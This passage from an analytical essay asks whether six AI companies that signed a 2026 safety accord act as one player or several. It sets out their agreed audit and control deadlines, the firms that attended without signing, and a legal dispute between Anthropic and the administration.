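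This arrangement would be odd if the six had been one player. A single owner worried about its models would probably compare them by one method and slow whichever project looked most dangerous. Separate firms would prefer commitments that don't change their positions in the race. They might also welcome a voluntary scheme if they thought it would make stricter laws less likely, although the text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law.

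The list of signers supports modelling the labs as several players. Amodei wanted the industry to coordinate on pace and Zuckerberg saw no need, yet both signed, because the accord doesn't settle their disagreement. It requires outside evaluation, which is close to the first of Amodei's three steps, but contains nothing that corresponds to the second. The accord attracts members by requiring little of them. Barrett's explanation for popular treaties, that full cooperation would gain their members little, doesn't quite fit AI safety, where full cooperation might gain the labs a great deal.

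Nvidia's membership would make a joint limit on speed even harder to agree on. It sells chips to the other five, so a slowdown might reduce its sales whichever lab was ahead. The chief executive of Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and leaders of the chip designer AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing. Treating the signers as "the AI industry" would leave out firms that supply much of the computing power.

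### What the signers did next

Government officials met representatives of all six signers on 3 December. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in xAI's place. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the participants agreed on the following dates.

| Date | What each company is supposed to have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
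| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls and held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Two months after signing, the companies had therefore accepted a common timetable and none had withdrawn. They also joined the government in repeating its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. A model that treated the signers as one player would have predicted their public conduct on these matters well enough.

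The companies did little else together. Each is to hire its own auditor and report to its own board. The White House said that they "will aim to" hold the committee meetings by January, which is weaker than a promise. When the officials met the companies, the first deadline was four weeks away, so it was too early to know whether the companies would keep even these commitments.

The accord didn't lead the government to treat the signers as a group in other disputes either. Anthropic signed it four days after the appeals court upheld the Department of War's designation. Two weeks later it was asking the same court for another hearing, and on 18 November the administration, which had also signed the accord, opposed the request. Michael's television interview came two days later. A modeller who merged the six companies into one player because they had signed together would have missed this conflict.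 One who merged the White House and the Department of War would struggle to explain why the government was promoting Anthropic as a responsible partner while calling it a security risk.

All six companies could meet the deadlines without having become one player, because hiring an auditor may be worth the money for each of them separately, particularly if customers or Congress would notice a firm that didn't. A better test would come if an auditor found a serious fault in one company's most advanced model just as a rival was about to release a competing one. Separate players would be tempted to carry on, while a group acting as one would hold back the faulty model and might also slow the rival so that the delay didn't change who led.
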